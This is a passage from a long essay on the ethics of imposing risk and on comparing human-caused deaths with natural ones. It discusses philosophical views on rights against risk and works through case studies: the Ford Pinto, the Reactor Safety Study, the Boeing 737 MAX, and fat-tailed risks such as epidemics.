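Steigleder concludes that every person has a right that others not expose them to a risk of serious enough harm "without sufficient reasons". Hansson proposed a similar *prima facie* right in 2000, meaning one that holds unless something overrides it. He thought that someone imposing a risk should therefore have to show why it is acceptable to expose a particular person, whom he calls Ms Smith, to it, whereas ordinary risk analysis only requires them to show that the risk is worth taking overall.

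The International Commission on Radiological Protection takes the other approach. Under its principle of justification, which Sumner and Gilmour quote, a practice must bring enough benefit "to the exposed individuals or to society" to offset the harm from radiation. Since the benefit can go to society, a practice can meet this test even when customers in Britain benefit and people elsewhere run the risk.

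Hansson noticed that mainstream economists usually refuse to recommend taking money from the rich to help the poor, because one person's gain can't simply cancel another's loss. Risk analysts do add up gains and losses across people, so they can recommend exposing a poor person to a danger, against that person's will, because richer people benefit. This contrast may be a little unfair to economists, many of whom accept cost-benefit analysis, but it is still fair to ask anyone who accepts one of these ideas and rejects the other why they do so.

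### What each exposed person could reject

Contractualism offers a way to decide when reasons are sufficient. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. An act must be justifiable to each person it affects, so the theory in its usual form compares individual people's objections and doesn't add up small ones into a large one.

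An example from Hansson shows how far this view can depart from counting deaths. Gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The managers can send in the only available repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying in an explosion just after finishing the job. Or they can vent the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a one in a thousand chance of being killed.

- Send the repairman: 0.9 expected deaths.
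- Vent the gas: 10,000 × 1 in 1,000 = 10 expected deaths.

Anyone who counts expected deaths will send the repairman. Hansson says only that a rational person might refuse, to avoid being unfair to one individual. A contractualist who compares chances person by person seems forced to go further and vent the gas, because a 90% chance of death gives someone a far stronger objection than a 0.1% chance does. That is hard to accept, since about ten people would then die. The managers may do best to ask the repairman, whose consent would remove most of the unfairness, but this doesn't help if the repairman says no.

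The theory also gives different answers depending on when people raise their objections. Before the krypton-85 leaves Sellafield, each person on earth can object to a chance of about 1 in 750 million of fatal cancer. Almost any benefit would outweigh that, so the release is easy to justify to anyone who gains from it, though most of the people exposed gained nothing. Afterwards, on average, six people have fatal cancers, and their objection is much stronger than that of a customer who would have paid a few pence more for electricity. Judged by these later objections, the release is wrong, but so are roads, because someone always dies on them and nobody's convenience outweighs a life.

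Sumner and Gilmour's London gunman helps test the first of these two views. Each Londoner's risk is about 1 in 7 million, which an average American faces in about nine minutes of ordinary life, so comparing it with other causes of death would make the gunman look negligible. A contractualist can still say that the police must stop him, because his wish to kill someone counts for nothing and so even a tiny objection outweighs it.

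But Sumner and Gilmour add that people would want to prevent the killing even if it did some good. They cite the British philosopher John Harris's "survival lottery" (1975), in which a society chooses healthy people at random and kills them so that doctors can use their organs to save others. Suppose that in a country of a million people, 200 a year die for lack of an organ, and killing 50 would save all 200. Everybody's yearly risk would fall from 200 in a million to 50 in a million. Nobody could object beforehand that the scheme worsened their own chances, yet most people find it appalling.

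So a policy must do more than improve everyone's prospects. Many people would say that people also have a right not to be killed as a means to others' ends. This is a reason to treat the krypton case differently, because the operator had no use for the six deaths and would have been glad if there were none.

### If every imposed risk violates a right

The standard objection to rights against risk is that they would let each of us veto almost everything other people do. If I have a right that you not increase my chance of being killed, you may not drive in the town where I live. If you have the same right, I may not heat my house with coal, because the smoke slightly raises your chance of lung disease.

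One might fix this by ignoring all risks below some level, such as one in a million. Nozick pointed out that this fits badly with the way rights usually work. Stealing a penny violates someone's rights, even though the loss is tiny. Someone who thinks rights protect people from even the smallest harm that is sure to happen can't easily explain why they shouldn't also protect people from very small probabilities of harm. Regulators can still choose a threshold, but they will have to base it on something other than a theory of rights.

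Hansson's reply is to change the question from how small a risk must be to what the exposed person gets in return. He reaches his answer by correcting a series of rules:

1. Nobody should be exposed to a risk unless a greater benefit outweighs it. This allows a factory owner to endanger the neighbours for profit.
2. The benefit must go to the person exposed. This would ban nearly all driving, since other people's journeys are of no use to me.
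3. Alternatively, people may share the same risk if the arrangement benefits each of them. I may drive because you may, but this covers only exchanges of like for like.
4. The risk must be part of a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. I live near a factory whose products I don't use, and someone else lives near the factory that makes mine.
5. The system must also be equitable.

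He adds the last condition because the fourth rule would permit a society in which a lower class does all the dangerous work and is only just better off than it would be outside society.

The final rule is a good reply to the paralysis objection. It permits driving, because people who never drive still eat food delivered by lorry and may one day need an ambulance. It is also stricter than a count of deaths, since it gives every exposed person a claim to a fair share of the benefits. But it is hard to check whether the rule is satisfied, because even for one town that would mean listing everyone's risks and benefits from every source. Hansson called the rule a preliminary proposal.

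Steigleder doubts that reciprocity can do the job. Pedestrians and cyclists who don't own cars don't impose the same risk on drivers that drivers impose on them, and if one counts all the risks that people impose on each other, it is hard to know whether they balance. Steigleder prefers to divide risks into two kinds:

- Risks to freedom are those that people may generally impose, because a ban would restrict them too much. They include risks of minor or fully repayable harm, such as passing on a cold or spilling coffee on a borrowed book. They also include serious dangers to single people that the person acting can reliably control.
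- Risks to well-being are all the others, and people may not impose them without a special reason. The reasons Steigleder gives are informed and voluntary consent, the greater importance of someone else's rights, and the lack of any acceptable way to avoid the risk.

On this account, driving is a risk to freedom if done carefully and a risk to well-being if done carelessly, and the same goes for using a gas stove. A disaster that could kill a great many people is always a risk to well-being, even if the operator appears to have it under control. The krypton would also be a risk to well-being, because nobody controls the gas once it is in the air.

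Unlike Hansson's rule, this explains why a speeding driver wrongs people even in a society with a fair system of roads. But it depends heavily on the phrase "reliably control". About 400 pedestrians a year die on British roads, and there are some 40 million drivers, so the average driver has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing one each year, or 1 in 2,000 over 50 years. Many of those deaths involve carelessness by the driver or the pedestrian, so a careful driver's chance is lower, but not zero. Steigleder has to say that the remaining chance is small enough, which again requires the threshold that Nozick thought a theory of rights couldn't supply.

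Anyone who believes in rights against risk probably has to accept some vagueness here. Accepting it seems better than denying that such rights exist, because the hard cases mostly involve careful people, and the boiler firm was careless.

### What a society answers for

Governments, like drivers and companies, cause deaths. They do so by licensing plants and building roads, and they fail to prevent many more. In "Justice and Nature" (1997), Thomas Nagel claimed that social institutions are responsible for inequalities that society causes but not for those that nature mainly causes. The same idea applies to risk. A government that licenses a reactor would be responsible for the cancers the reactor causes in a way that it isn't responsible for cancers from cosmic rays. It could still have excellent reasons, such as compassion, to pay for cancer wards.

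*Naturally and Socially Caused Inequalities*, an article in *Res Publica*, criticises Nagel's view by separating two senses of "responsible". Someone is causally responsible for an outcome if they brought it about, and substantively responsible if they have to answer for it. The article accepts that Nagel picks out real conditions under which institutions don't have to answer for an inequality. But it denies that having a natural cause is one of them, and recommends dropping the natural/social distinction.

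The critic seems to be right that someone can be responsible for a harm that has a natural cause. Phenylketonuria, for example, is an inherited condition that causes severe brain damage unless a baby goes on a special diet, and a cheap blood test soon after birth can detect it. If a health service stopped doing the test to save money, it would be responsible for the brain damage even though the cause was natural. A landlord who knows about radon in a cellar flat could also be responsible for the harm it does. Engels's charge against English society doesn't depend on whether typhus is natural either.

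A government that causes a death still normally has to justify itself, whereas if it only failed to prevent a death, someone first has to show that it could have done so at a reasonable cost, or that preventing the death was its job. This difference is enough to support the complaint about comparisons with natural deaths, because a toll of 130,000 cancers includes some deaths that the government has to answer for and many that it doesn't.

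### The neutral rescuer

Do these wrongs matter to people who had no part in them? A paramedic with one ambulance, for example, might be able to save only one of two women of the same age. One has burns from a boiler that burst because of the maker's negligence, and the other has had a heart attack.

Those who think that a death counts the same whatever its cause will tell the paramedic to toss a coin. Others think that the burned woman should have priority, because her death would be a wrong as well as a loss. If a second heart patient could share the ambulance with the first, those who count deaths will save the two. Those who give negligence extra weight have to say how much, and they could choose the burned woman only if that weight made her life count for more than the other two combined.

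Traditional thinking about doing and allowing gives the paramedic no reason to favour her. On that account, each person has a special responsibility for their own actions, so the valve maker's wrong is not the paramedic's concern. The philosopher Kieran Setiya challenged this in "Must Consequentialists Kill?" (2018). He argued that if you should not harm one person to benefit others, "you should not want others to do so either". A bystander should therefore hope that nobody kills one person to save five. If everyone has reason to hope for this, consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, can accept it too, and don't have to kill the one.

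The blog post *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* (2021) also argues that bystanders should not prefer that one person be killed to save others. But it uses this point against people who believe in constraints on such killing, as part of an argument that constraints make killing seem trivial. So even some opponents of constraints agree that if the killing is wrong, everyone has a reason against it, not only the killer.

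Setiya's principle is about what to want while someone is deciding whether to harm a person, so it doesn't imply that the paramedic should favour the burned woman. When the ambulance arrives, the maker has already been negligent, and saving her will only change whether that negligence kills her. The paramedic also harms nobody by choosing the heart patient.

The better answer is probably to toss the coin and to save the two. A coin gives each woman an even chance. If the paramedic always favours victims of negligence, the heart patient's chance falls to zero because of something a stranger did to someone else, and she could reasonably reject that. A small preference may be justified as a tie-breaker, but one large enough to outweigh two lives would be very unfair to those two people.

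Things change if the valve maker is driving the ambulance. If the maker leaves the burned woman to die, it will have killed her, whereas the heart patients would die of a disease it didn't cause. This is close to Foot's case of the blocked road, and it is at least plausible that the maker should go to the woman first, even though two heart patients need help. Few people would say the same if there were 200 patients. Even if the maker rightly saved the two, it would still owe something to the woman's family. Hansson similarly says that good reasons override an exposed person's right without cancelling it.

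A health minister who divides a budget between cancer wards and heart wards is usually in the paramedic's position, and should look at how many lives the money will save. The fact that far more people die of heart disease can be a good reason for the minister to spend more on heart wards. But the operator of a plant is in the maker's position, and that fact does not excuse the operator for causing deaths.

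### The Ford Pinto

Ford is the best-known example of a company that supposedly counted deaths when it should have prevented them. Its Pinto, a small car that went on sale in 1970, had a fuel tank behind the rear axle, where a rear collision could crush it. *Pinto Madness* (1977), an investigation in the magazine Mother Jones, reported that Ford's engineers knew this before production, and that by "conservative estimates" 500 people had burned to death who would not otherwise have been seriously injured. It said the figure might be as high as 900.

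The article became famous for an internal Ford memorandum on fuel leaks, whose figures Mother Jones (1977) also printed on their own:

| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **All benefits** | | | **$49.5 million** |
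| Cars and light trucks to modify | 12.5 million | $11 | **$137.5 million** |

According to its heading, the memo's figures concern a "static rollover test", a proposed federal rule about leaks from overturned cars, not rear-end collisions. That alone casts doubt on the usual story that Ford compared the cost of fixing the Pinto with the cost of paying off its victims, and chose to pay the victims. The figures also cover 12.5 million vehicles, far more than the number of Pintos.

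"The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case" (1991), by the UCLA law professor Gary Schwartz, sets out the errors in the popular account of the Ford memo. The memo covered cars from all American manufacturers. Ford wrote it in 1973, when Pintos had been on the road for more than two years, and sent it to the federal safety regulator to argue against the rule. It didn't estimate what Ford would pay in lawsuits. The $200,000 it assigned to each death was the regulator's own figure, mostly for lost production, with $10,000 for the victim's pain and suffering.

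Ford's arithmetic was an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and the low value it put on a life decided the result. After subtracting the value of the injuries and vehicle losses it would have prevented, the change would have cost $124 million to prevent 180 deaths, or about $690,000 each. The Environmental Protection Agency's later figure of $6.1 million per life is worth roughly $1.5 million in 1973 dollars. At that value, the benefits come to more than $280 million, about twice the full cost, and the same method would have favoured the safety rule.

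### The Grimshaw trial

The evidence against Ford in court was different. In May 1972 a six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and a Ford Galaxie that had braked to between 28 and 37 miles an hour hit it from behind. The Pinto caught fire. Lilly Gray, the driver, died a few days later, and Richard Grimshaw, a 13-year-old passenger, survived with disfiguring burns.

The California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981) describes crash tests in which a Pinto's fuel tank failed at 21 miles an hour. It lists possible remedies with their prices, including a shield between the tank and the axle housing for $2.35 a car. A package of stronger structure, smoother axle, better bumper and more crush space would have cost $15.30 and protected the tank at 34 to 38 miles an hour, which covers most of the range of possible speeds for the Galaxie. The judges also quote an internal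 report, discussed by managers in April 1971, that recommended putting off a protective lining for the tanks of several Ford models until 1976, which would save $10.9 million. This report is much closer to what people imagine the famous memo to be, although the passage the court quotes doesn't mention deaths.

A former Ford executive testified that senior managers knew about the tests and went ahead to save money. The court found substantial evidence of "conscious disregard" for the probability that customers would be hurt. As is normal on appeal, it read the evidence in the way most favourable to the winning side, so its account describes what a jury could reasonably believe and is not a neutral history.

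The damages show the difference between a loss and a wrong. The jury awarded Gray's family about $560,000 and Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation, after deductions for earlier settlements. It then awarded Grimshaw a further $125 million to punish Ford. The trial judge cut this to $3.5 million, and the appeal court upheld the reduced sum after considering how reprehensible Ford's conduct was, how rich the company was and what would deter others. The compensation would have been the same if Ford had been liable despite taking every possible care.

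### The Pinto and other small cars

Schwartz also thought people had exaggerated the danger. WardsAuto's *My Somewhat Begrudging Apology To Ford Pinto* reports that he counted 27 deaths, while *Mother Jones* had claimed at least 500. The Autopian, a car website, compares the magazine's claim with federal figures for deaths per million vehicles in 1975 and 1976, which put the Pinto in the middle of the range for small cars.

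This comparison would have helped someone choosing a small car in 1975. A buyer who avoided the Pinto because of the fires and bought a Volkswagen Beetle would have been, if anything, slightly more likely to die. The comparison also rebuts the claim that the Pinto was uniquely deadly.

The overall death rate can't show whether the fuel tank was acceptable. About 300 people a year died for every million small cars like the Pinto, nearly all of them in crashes that had nothing to do with fuel tanks. If 27 people died in fires over six or seven years, among roughly a million cars on average, the fires killed about four people per million cars a year. That is little more than 1% of the total, so a dangerous tank would barely change an average car's death rate. Schwartz found that the Pinto did somewhat worse than other small cars on the narrower measure of deaths in rear-end fires.

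The useful comparison is between a Pinto with the shield and one without it. Ford recalled about 1.5 million cars in 1978. Fitting the $2.35 shield to all of them during production would have cost about $3.5 million. If it had prevented 18 of the 27 deaths, the cost would have been under $200,000 per death prevented, which was acceptable even at the regulator's low value for a life. The $15.30 package would have cost about $850,000 per death if it had prevented all 27. Both figures leave out the people who survived with burns, so the case for the changes was stronger.

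On these figures, someone who counts deaths properly would also condemn Ford's decision, at least about the shield. The two views would differ only if the remedy had been too expensive to pass the test. Someone who counts deaths would then let Ford sell the car as it was, but on Steigleder's account Ford would still need the informed consent of the people in it. Lilly Gray could not consent to a danger that only Ford knew about, and consent from buyers would not cover passengers such as Richard Grimshaw.

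Ford raised a version of the paralysis objection in court. The trial judge had told the jury that it could infer malice if Ford acted in conscious disregard of the "possible results". Ford argued that this would condemn almost every design decision, because a safer design is almost always possible. The appeal judges agreed that the rule should refer to probable injury, but they upheld the verdict because the jurors had also been told that Ford did not have to build the safest possible car, and the plaintiffs had argued that injuries were a virtual certainty.

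## Whether the two sets of deaths can be measured on one scale

The two estimates of deaths in Pinto fires, 27 and 500, differ by a factor of almost twenty. But the fires had already happened, so Schwartz could check the figure against the records. Comparisons of deaths from a new technology with natural deaths often rest on weaker evidence, because doctors have certified the natural deaths, while engineers have to calculate how many people the technology will kill. Anyone who compares the two numbers needs to know how good the calculation is, even if they think a death counts the same whatever its cause.

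### Counted deaths and calculated ones

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, wanted an estimate of how likely a major reactor accident was and how many people it would kill. It recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, one of the commission's advisers found Rasmussen's method persuasive but wondered whether they dared to attempt such a study yet.

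The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over reactor regulation, published the results three years later as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). The *Reactor Safety Study* explains that Rasmussen's team had to estimate the risks rather than measure them, because none of the roughly 50 plants then running had ever released a significant amount of radioactivity.

The team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one of those systems and works back to the pump failures, valve failures and human errors that could cause it. Engineers often know how frequently these occur. As an invented example, suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, the emergency cooling fails one time in 100, and the building around the reactor leaks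 one time in 10. A burst pipe then leads to a release of radioactivity about once in a million years.

By adding up thousands of such paths, the team estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, and that most meltdowns would kill nobody. It then set the risk of dying in a reactor accident beside other risks:

| Cause of death | One person's chance in a year |
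|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 1 in 4,000 |
| Falls | 1 in 10,000 |
| Air travel | 1 in 100,000 |
| Lightning | 1 in 2 million |
| Accidents at 100 nuclear reactors | 1 in 5 billion |

The first four figures come from counts of deaths, and the last comes from the trees. The team also calculated that 100 reactors had a one-in-a-million chance each year of an accident that killed 1,000 people or more, and pointed out that a meteorite was equally likely to kill that many Americans. Nobody has ever seen a meteorite do so, and the team calculated that probability with similar techniques, so the comparison is between two modeled estimates.

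Operating experience supported only part of the result. Reactors of this type had run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown. If the true rate had been one meltdown in 67 reactor-years, a clean record that long would still have happened by luck about 5% of the time. The record could therefore rule out only rates higher than that with 95% confidence. The team's estimate was 300 times lower, and the support for that lower figure came from its fault trees.

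### The Lewis review

In 1977, after a senior congressman complained about Rasmussen's study, the NRC asked seven experts to review it under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the study a conscientious and honest effort and thought its method sound. They couldn't tell whether its estimate of the chance of a meltdown was too high or too low, but they were certain that it understated the uncertainty, though they couldn't say by how much.

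Some of the errors made reactors look safer than they were. The most important concerned failures with a common cause. If two pumps each fail independently one time in 1,000, both fail together one time in a million. But if a fire or an earthquake also stops both pumps one time in 100,000, the pair fails about eleven times as often. Lewis and colleagues found that the team had combined probabilities incorrectly when it dismissed earthquakes as a minor contributor, and they were not convinced that fires and human mistakes were minor either.

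Other errors overstated the risk. For example, the team had given operators no credit for improvising, as operators did during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The reviewers saw no way to weigh these errors against the ones that understated the risk.

The team defended its method with evidence that included 50 cases where a predicted failure rate was within a factor of four of the observed one. The reviewers were also unimpressed by this defence, because the successful predictions were for simple things such as meters and switches, where the failure rate depends on a single part. The team also said that radioactive strontium seeping into a river would stay well below the legal limit, but the reviewers used the team's own numbers and calculated a level ten times the limit.

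The reviewers' harshest remarks were about the executive summary, which contained the comparisons. In its graphs, the lines for fires, dam failures and other hazards began with recorded accidents and continued into much larger ones that had never occurred. Earlier critics had asked the team to mark where the recorded accidents ended, but it hadn't done so. Critics had also asked it to change the label "fatalities" to "early fatalities", because the graphs left out people who would die of cancer years later. A footnote explained this, but most people who look at a graph don't read its footnotes.

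The omission was large. For an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year, the summary's figures imply fewer than ten early deaths and 170 cancer deaths a year. If that rate lasted for 30 years, the accident would cause about 5,000 cancer deaths. The summary does mention the 170 deaths, but it compares them with the 17,000 cancer deaths normally expected each year among the 10 million people exposed, and concludes that nobody could detect the increase.

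In January 1979 the NRC accepted the review's findings. Hendrie (1979), its chairman, sent Congress a statement withdrawing any past endorsement of the executive summary and saying that the commission did not consider the study's estimate of the overall risk reliable. The NRC also told its staff not to use the study's overall results to compare nuclear power with other risks without indicating how uncertain the estimates were.

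People in the nuclear industry thought Lewis and colleagues had been too harsh. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which defends an earlier review by the Electric Power Research Institute, argues that the estimated risk was probably 12 times too high and could not be as much as four times too low. But it says the error bars were 13 times too small. *WASH-1400* (1981), a journal article named after the study's report number, says the error bounds were perhaps understated, but not necessarily "greatly". The two sides disagreed about the size of the risk, but neither thought the original error bars were clearly wide enough.

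Later events suggest that the study's estimate of the meltdown rate, at least, was too low. Ten weeks after Hendrie's statement, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. By the end of 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, and five had suffered severe meltdowns (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three at Fukushima). That is one meltdown per 2,900 reactor-years, about seven times the study's rate. The comparison is rough, since the study covered only American reactors and Chernobyl had a very different design.

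How much an error in the estimate matters depends on the conclusion being drawn. If the figure of 1 in 5 billion for early deaths from reactor accidents were a thousand times too low, the true risk would be 1 in 5 million, which is still 1,250 times smaller than the risk from motor vehicles. The ranking of the two would therefore hold even with an error that large, but the claim that a deadly reactor accident is as unlikely as a deadly meteorite would not.

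Regulators still make comparisons of this kind. The Atomic Insights blog post *State of the art analysis of the potential consequences* quotes a newer NRC study in which the calculated risk of fatal cancer from selected accidents was thousands of times lower than the NRC's safety goal and millions of times lower than the general risk. The second comparison follows from the first, because the safety goal is 0.1% of the general cancer risk, and both depend on the same modeled estimate.

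### The Boeing 737 MAX

Even when people can count the deaths from a technology, the count sometimes misleads. On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. Together the crashes caused 346 deaths, compared with about 170,000 deaths worldwide every day.

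- Deaths per minute: 170,000 ÷ 1,440 minutes ≈ 118.
- Time taken for 346 deaths: 346 ÷ 118 ≈ 2.9 minutes.

The two crashes killed about as many people as ordinarily die worldwide in three minutes. That comparison counts only past deaths, and in December 2018, after the first crash, regulators needed to know how likely the aircraft was to crash again.

In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. Every 737 MAX had this software, and Boeing planned to build thousands more. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive on 7 November telling pilots how to respond. FlightGlobal reports that on 3 December the FAA completed an analysis of what would happen if nobody corrected the flaw. The agency expected as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of a fleet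 of 4,800 aircraft, which Good Morning America puts at about 45 years.

If each crash killed 173 people, the average for the first two, 15 crashes would kill about 2,600. That is nearly 14 times as many as had died when the forecast was made, but it is still tiny compared with natural deaths. At the present rate, about 2.8 billion people will die in the next 45 years, and 2,600 is about one in a million of them.

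The FAA decided to let the aircraft keep flying. Its head, Steve Dickson, later defended the decision at a congressional hearing in 2019, saying the agency had believed the emergency directive was sufficient (Aerospace America). The FAA's own figures make the decision easier to understand. Boeing was preparing a software fix, and fewer than 400 of the planned 4,800 aircraft were in service. If the fix took six months, the FAA's estimate of 15 crashes over the life of the whole fleet implied a chance of only one or two in a hundred of a crash in the meantime.

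The second crash came 97 days after the FAA's analysis. The FAA may have been unlucky, but its estimate of 15 crashes was probably much too low. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the FAA assumed 99 out of 100 crews would react correctly within ten seconds. At that rate, 15 crashes would mean about 1,500 crews facing the fault. Three crews are known to have faced it by March 2019, and two of them crashed. The third landed safely, flying the Lion Air plane the day before it crashed. If two-thirds of 1,500 crews failed, there would be 1,000 crashes. Three cases are far too few to establish that fraction, but even if only one crew in ten failed, there would be 150.

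The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash. In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff blamed Boeing's design and the FAA's oversight, and listed faulty assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond among the causes. A National Academies of Sciences panel later recommended 13 changes to how the FAA assesses risk. The Columbian reports that the FAA declined to discuss the December 2018 assessment with the panel.

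In January 2021 the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the FAA about changes to MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility under an agreement that let it avoid trial. In 2024 the department said Boeing had broken that agreement, but in May 2025 it agreed not to prosecute. According to Fortune (2025), Boeing promised in return to pay or invest a further $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for families, and safety and quality measures. A judge dismissed the charge that November.

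Some of the families challenged the deal, and a panel of Fifth Circuit appeal judges rejected their challenge on 31 March 2026 (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026). Two weeks later the families asked the full court to review that decision (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*). Boeing has settled most of the civil cases. In the few that went to a jury, awards to families of people killed in Ethiopia included $49.5 million in May 2026 and $29 million in August (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Boeing må betale millionerstatning til etterlatte etter flystyrt*, in Norwegian).

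### Accidents as signals

The psychologist Paul Slovic, who co-wrote the chemical industry's manual on risk comparisons, argued in "Perception of Risk" (1987) that a death toll is a poor measure of an accident's importance, because an accident matters partly for what it signals about future accidents. A train crash that kills many people may cause little alarm outside the families concerned, because people understand trains and the crash doesn't change what they expect. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause enormous alarm if people take it as a sign that experts don't have the technology under control. Slovic's main example was Three Mile Island, which killed nobody at the time but led to stricter regulation and greater public opposition to nuclear power around the world.

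Slovic was describing how people react, but the reaction can also be good reasoning. Suppose engineers think there is a 1% chance that a new aircraft has a hidden defect that will make it crash once in 250,000 flights, and a 99% chance that it is sound and will crash once in 5 million. Here is how far the crashes should change their minds, using the standard rule for updating probabilities (Bayes' theorem):

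| What has happened | Chance that the aircraft has the defect |
|---|---|
| No flights yet | 1% |
| One crash in the first 250,000 flights | 7% |
| Two crashes in the first 500,000 flights | 38% |

The engineers would be much surer still if investigators found the same fault in both crashes. But doctors learn almost nothing new from an extra death from heart disease, because they already know the death rate from millions of earlier cases.

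A death from disease can be a signal too, if the disease is new. By 22 January 2020 the Chinese authorities had reported 17 deaths from a novel coronavirus, about as many as occur worldwide from all causes in nine seconds. Countries have since reported more than 7 million deaths from the virus. A doctor would class most of these as natural, wherever the virus came from. The first 17 deaths, like the first 189 on a 737 MAX, were important because people knew so little about the hazard.

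The signal can also be misleading. A widely publicized accident may reveal a fault that engineers have already fixed everywhere else, or one that was only ever possible at a single old plant. Finding out requires an investigation, and the number of victims helps little with that.

### Risks that can multiply

The coronavirus also illustrates an argument by Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about probability. In *Skin in the Game* (2018), he objects to the claim that epidemics or terrorism deserve little worry because everyday accidents kill more people. He argues that people shouldn't use past death counts to compare a risk that can multiply with one that can't.

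Deaths from falls are nearly independent, because one person's fall rarely causes another's. Falls killed 17,827 Americans in the year that Rasmussen's team used for its table. If those deaths were fully independent, chance alone would move the total by only about 130 in a typical year, and the total would essentially never double. Infections are not independent, because each case can cause others. If every infected person infects two more, a single case leads to over a million new cases in the twentieth round.

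The result is a fat-tailed risk, which means that rare, very large events account for most of the total harm. Two invented risks show the problem:

| | Faulty heaters | Laboratory virus |
|---|---|---|
| How it kills | Each of a million owners has a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year | 1 in 1,000 chance a year of an escape that kills 100,000 people |
| Average deaths a year | 100 | 100 |
| Deaths in an ordinary year | About 100 | 0 |
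| A very bad year | 150, about once in a million years | 100,000, about once in a thousand years |
| Most likely total after 50 years | About 5,000 | 0 |

Both risks have the same expected deaths, but a 50-year average of past deaths is always badly wrong for the virus. There is a 95% chance that the virus will not have escaped in that time, in which case heaters will have killed 5,000 people and the laboratory none. If it has escaped, the average will be at least 2,000 deaths a year, which is at least 20 times too high.

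In this example one can at least work out the true average, because the worst case is fixed. Suppose instead that a hazard kills 1,000 people once in 10 years, 10,000 once in 100 years, 100,000 once in 1,000 years, and so on up to a billion. Each size of event adds 100 deaths a year to the average, so the seven sizes together add 700. A century of records would probably include events of the smallest size and perhaps one of the next, and would suggest an average of 100 to 200. Most of the danger comes from events too rare to have happened yet. Taleb and the statistician Pasquale Cirillo found a similar pattern in a 2020 study of 72 epidemics over 2,500 years. The largest epidemics caused so many of the deaths that the average of past deaths was no guide to future ones. Past records can't include the extreme case, an event that kills everybody, because no one would have survived it.

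Taleb's warning sometimes applies more to natural deaths than to human-caused ones. The Reactor Safety Study estimated that in the United States an air crash would kill 100 people or more once every 2 years, and an earthquake once every 20. It estimated that a crash would kill 1,000 or more once every 2,000 years, and an earthquake once every 50. Earthquakes have the fatter tail in this comparison, mostly because an aircraft can hold only so many people.

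One objection to Taleb is that anyone can invent a terrible worst case. If the chance that the virus escapes is 1 in 10,000 a year rather than 1 in 1,000, the average falls from 100 deaths a year to 10. Fifty years without an escape hardly helps to tell which figure is right, since a clean record is 99.5% likely at the lower chance and 95% likely at the higher one. The estimate would have to come from a model of the laboratory, with all the problems that Lewis and colleagues found in the model of reactors. This uncertainty is a good reason to be careful about fat-tailed risks, but the small number of deaths so far doesn't show that the risks are small.

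### Per year, per trip or per hour

Even when the counts are accurate, one has to divide them by something, and the choice can reverse a comparison. The best-known example comes from British travel figures from the 1990s, which Roger Ford published in the magazine *Modern Railways* in 2000:

| | Deaths per billion kilometres | Deaths per billion journeys | Deaths per billion hours |
|---|---|---|---|
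| Car | 3.1 | 40 | 130 |
| Train | 0.6 | 20 | 30 |
| Plane | 0.05 | 117 | 31 |

Planes are about 60 times safer than cars per kilometre, four times safer per hour, and three times more dangerous per journey. These figures differ mainly because the average flight is much longer than the average drive. Someone who has to get from London to Edinburgh should use the per-kilometre figure, because the distance is fixed. The per-hour figure is more useful for deciding whether to fly somewhere for a holiday or stay at home.

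Comparisons with natural deaths have the same problem. By the time the FAA grounded it, the 737 MAX had made roughly half a million flights and crashed twice, killing everyone on board, so a passenger's risk was about 4 in a million per flight. Consider an American who took four two-hour flights on it in a year:

- Per year: 4 flights × 4 in a million = 16 in a million. The average American's risk of dying from any cause is about 8,400 in a million, so the flights add 0.2%.
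- Per hour: 4 in a million ÷ 2 hours = 2 in a million. The average American's risk is about 1 in a million per hour, so being on board triples it.

Both calculations are correct. The yearly figure looks small because people are exposed to disease for all 8,760 hours of the year and to the aircraft for only eight. The comparison also depends on age: a 40-year-old's risk of death from all causes is about a quarter of the average, so the aircraft multiplied that person's hourly risk by about ten.

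An airline choosing aircraft doesn't need either sum. Earlier models of the 737 had a fatal crash about once in 5 million flights, so the 737 MAX was about 20 times as dangerous for the same journey. The MAX's crash rate is rough because it is based on only two crashes, but it would have to be about 20 times too high for the MAX to be as safe as the earlier models.

### Whether better estimates would be enough

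Someone can accept all of these objections and still believe that every death counts the same. They can ask for realistic error bars on calculated risks, include late cancers, revise the estimate after each accident, give full weight to rare disasters, and choose the denominator that fits the decision. Rasmussen's critics wanted most of these things too, and Lewis and colleagues concluded that the NRC should use his method more.

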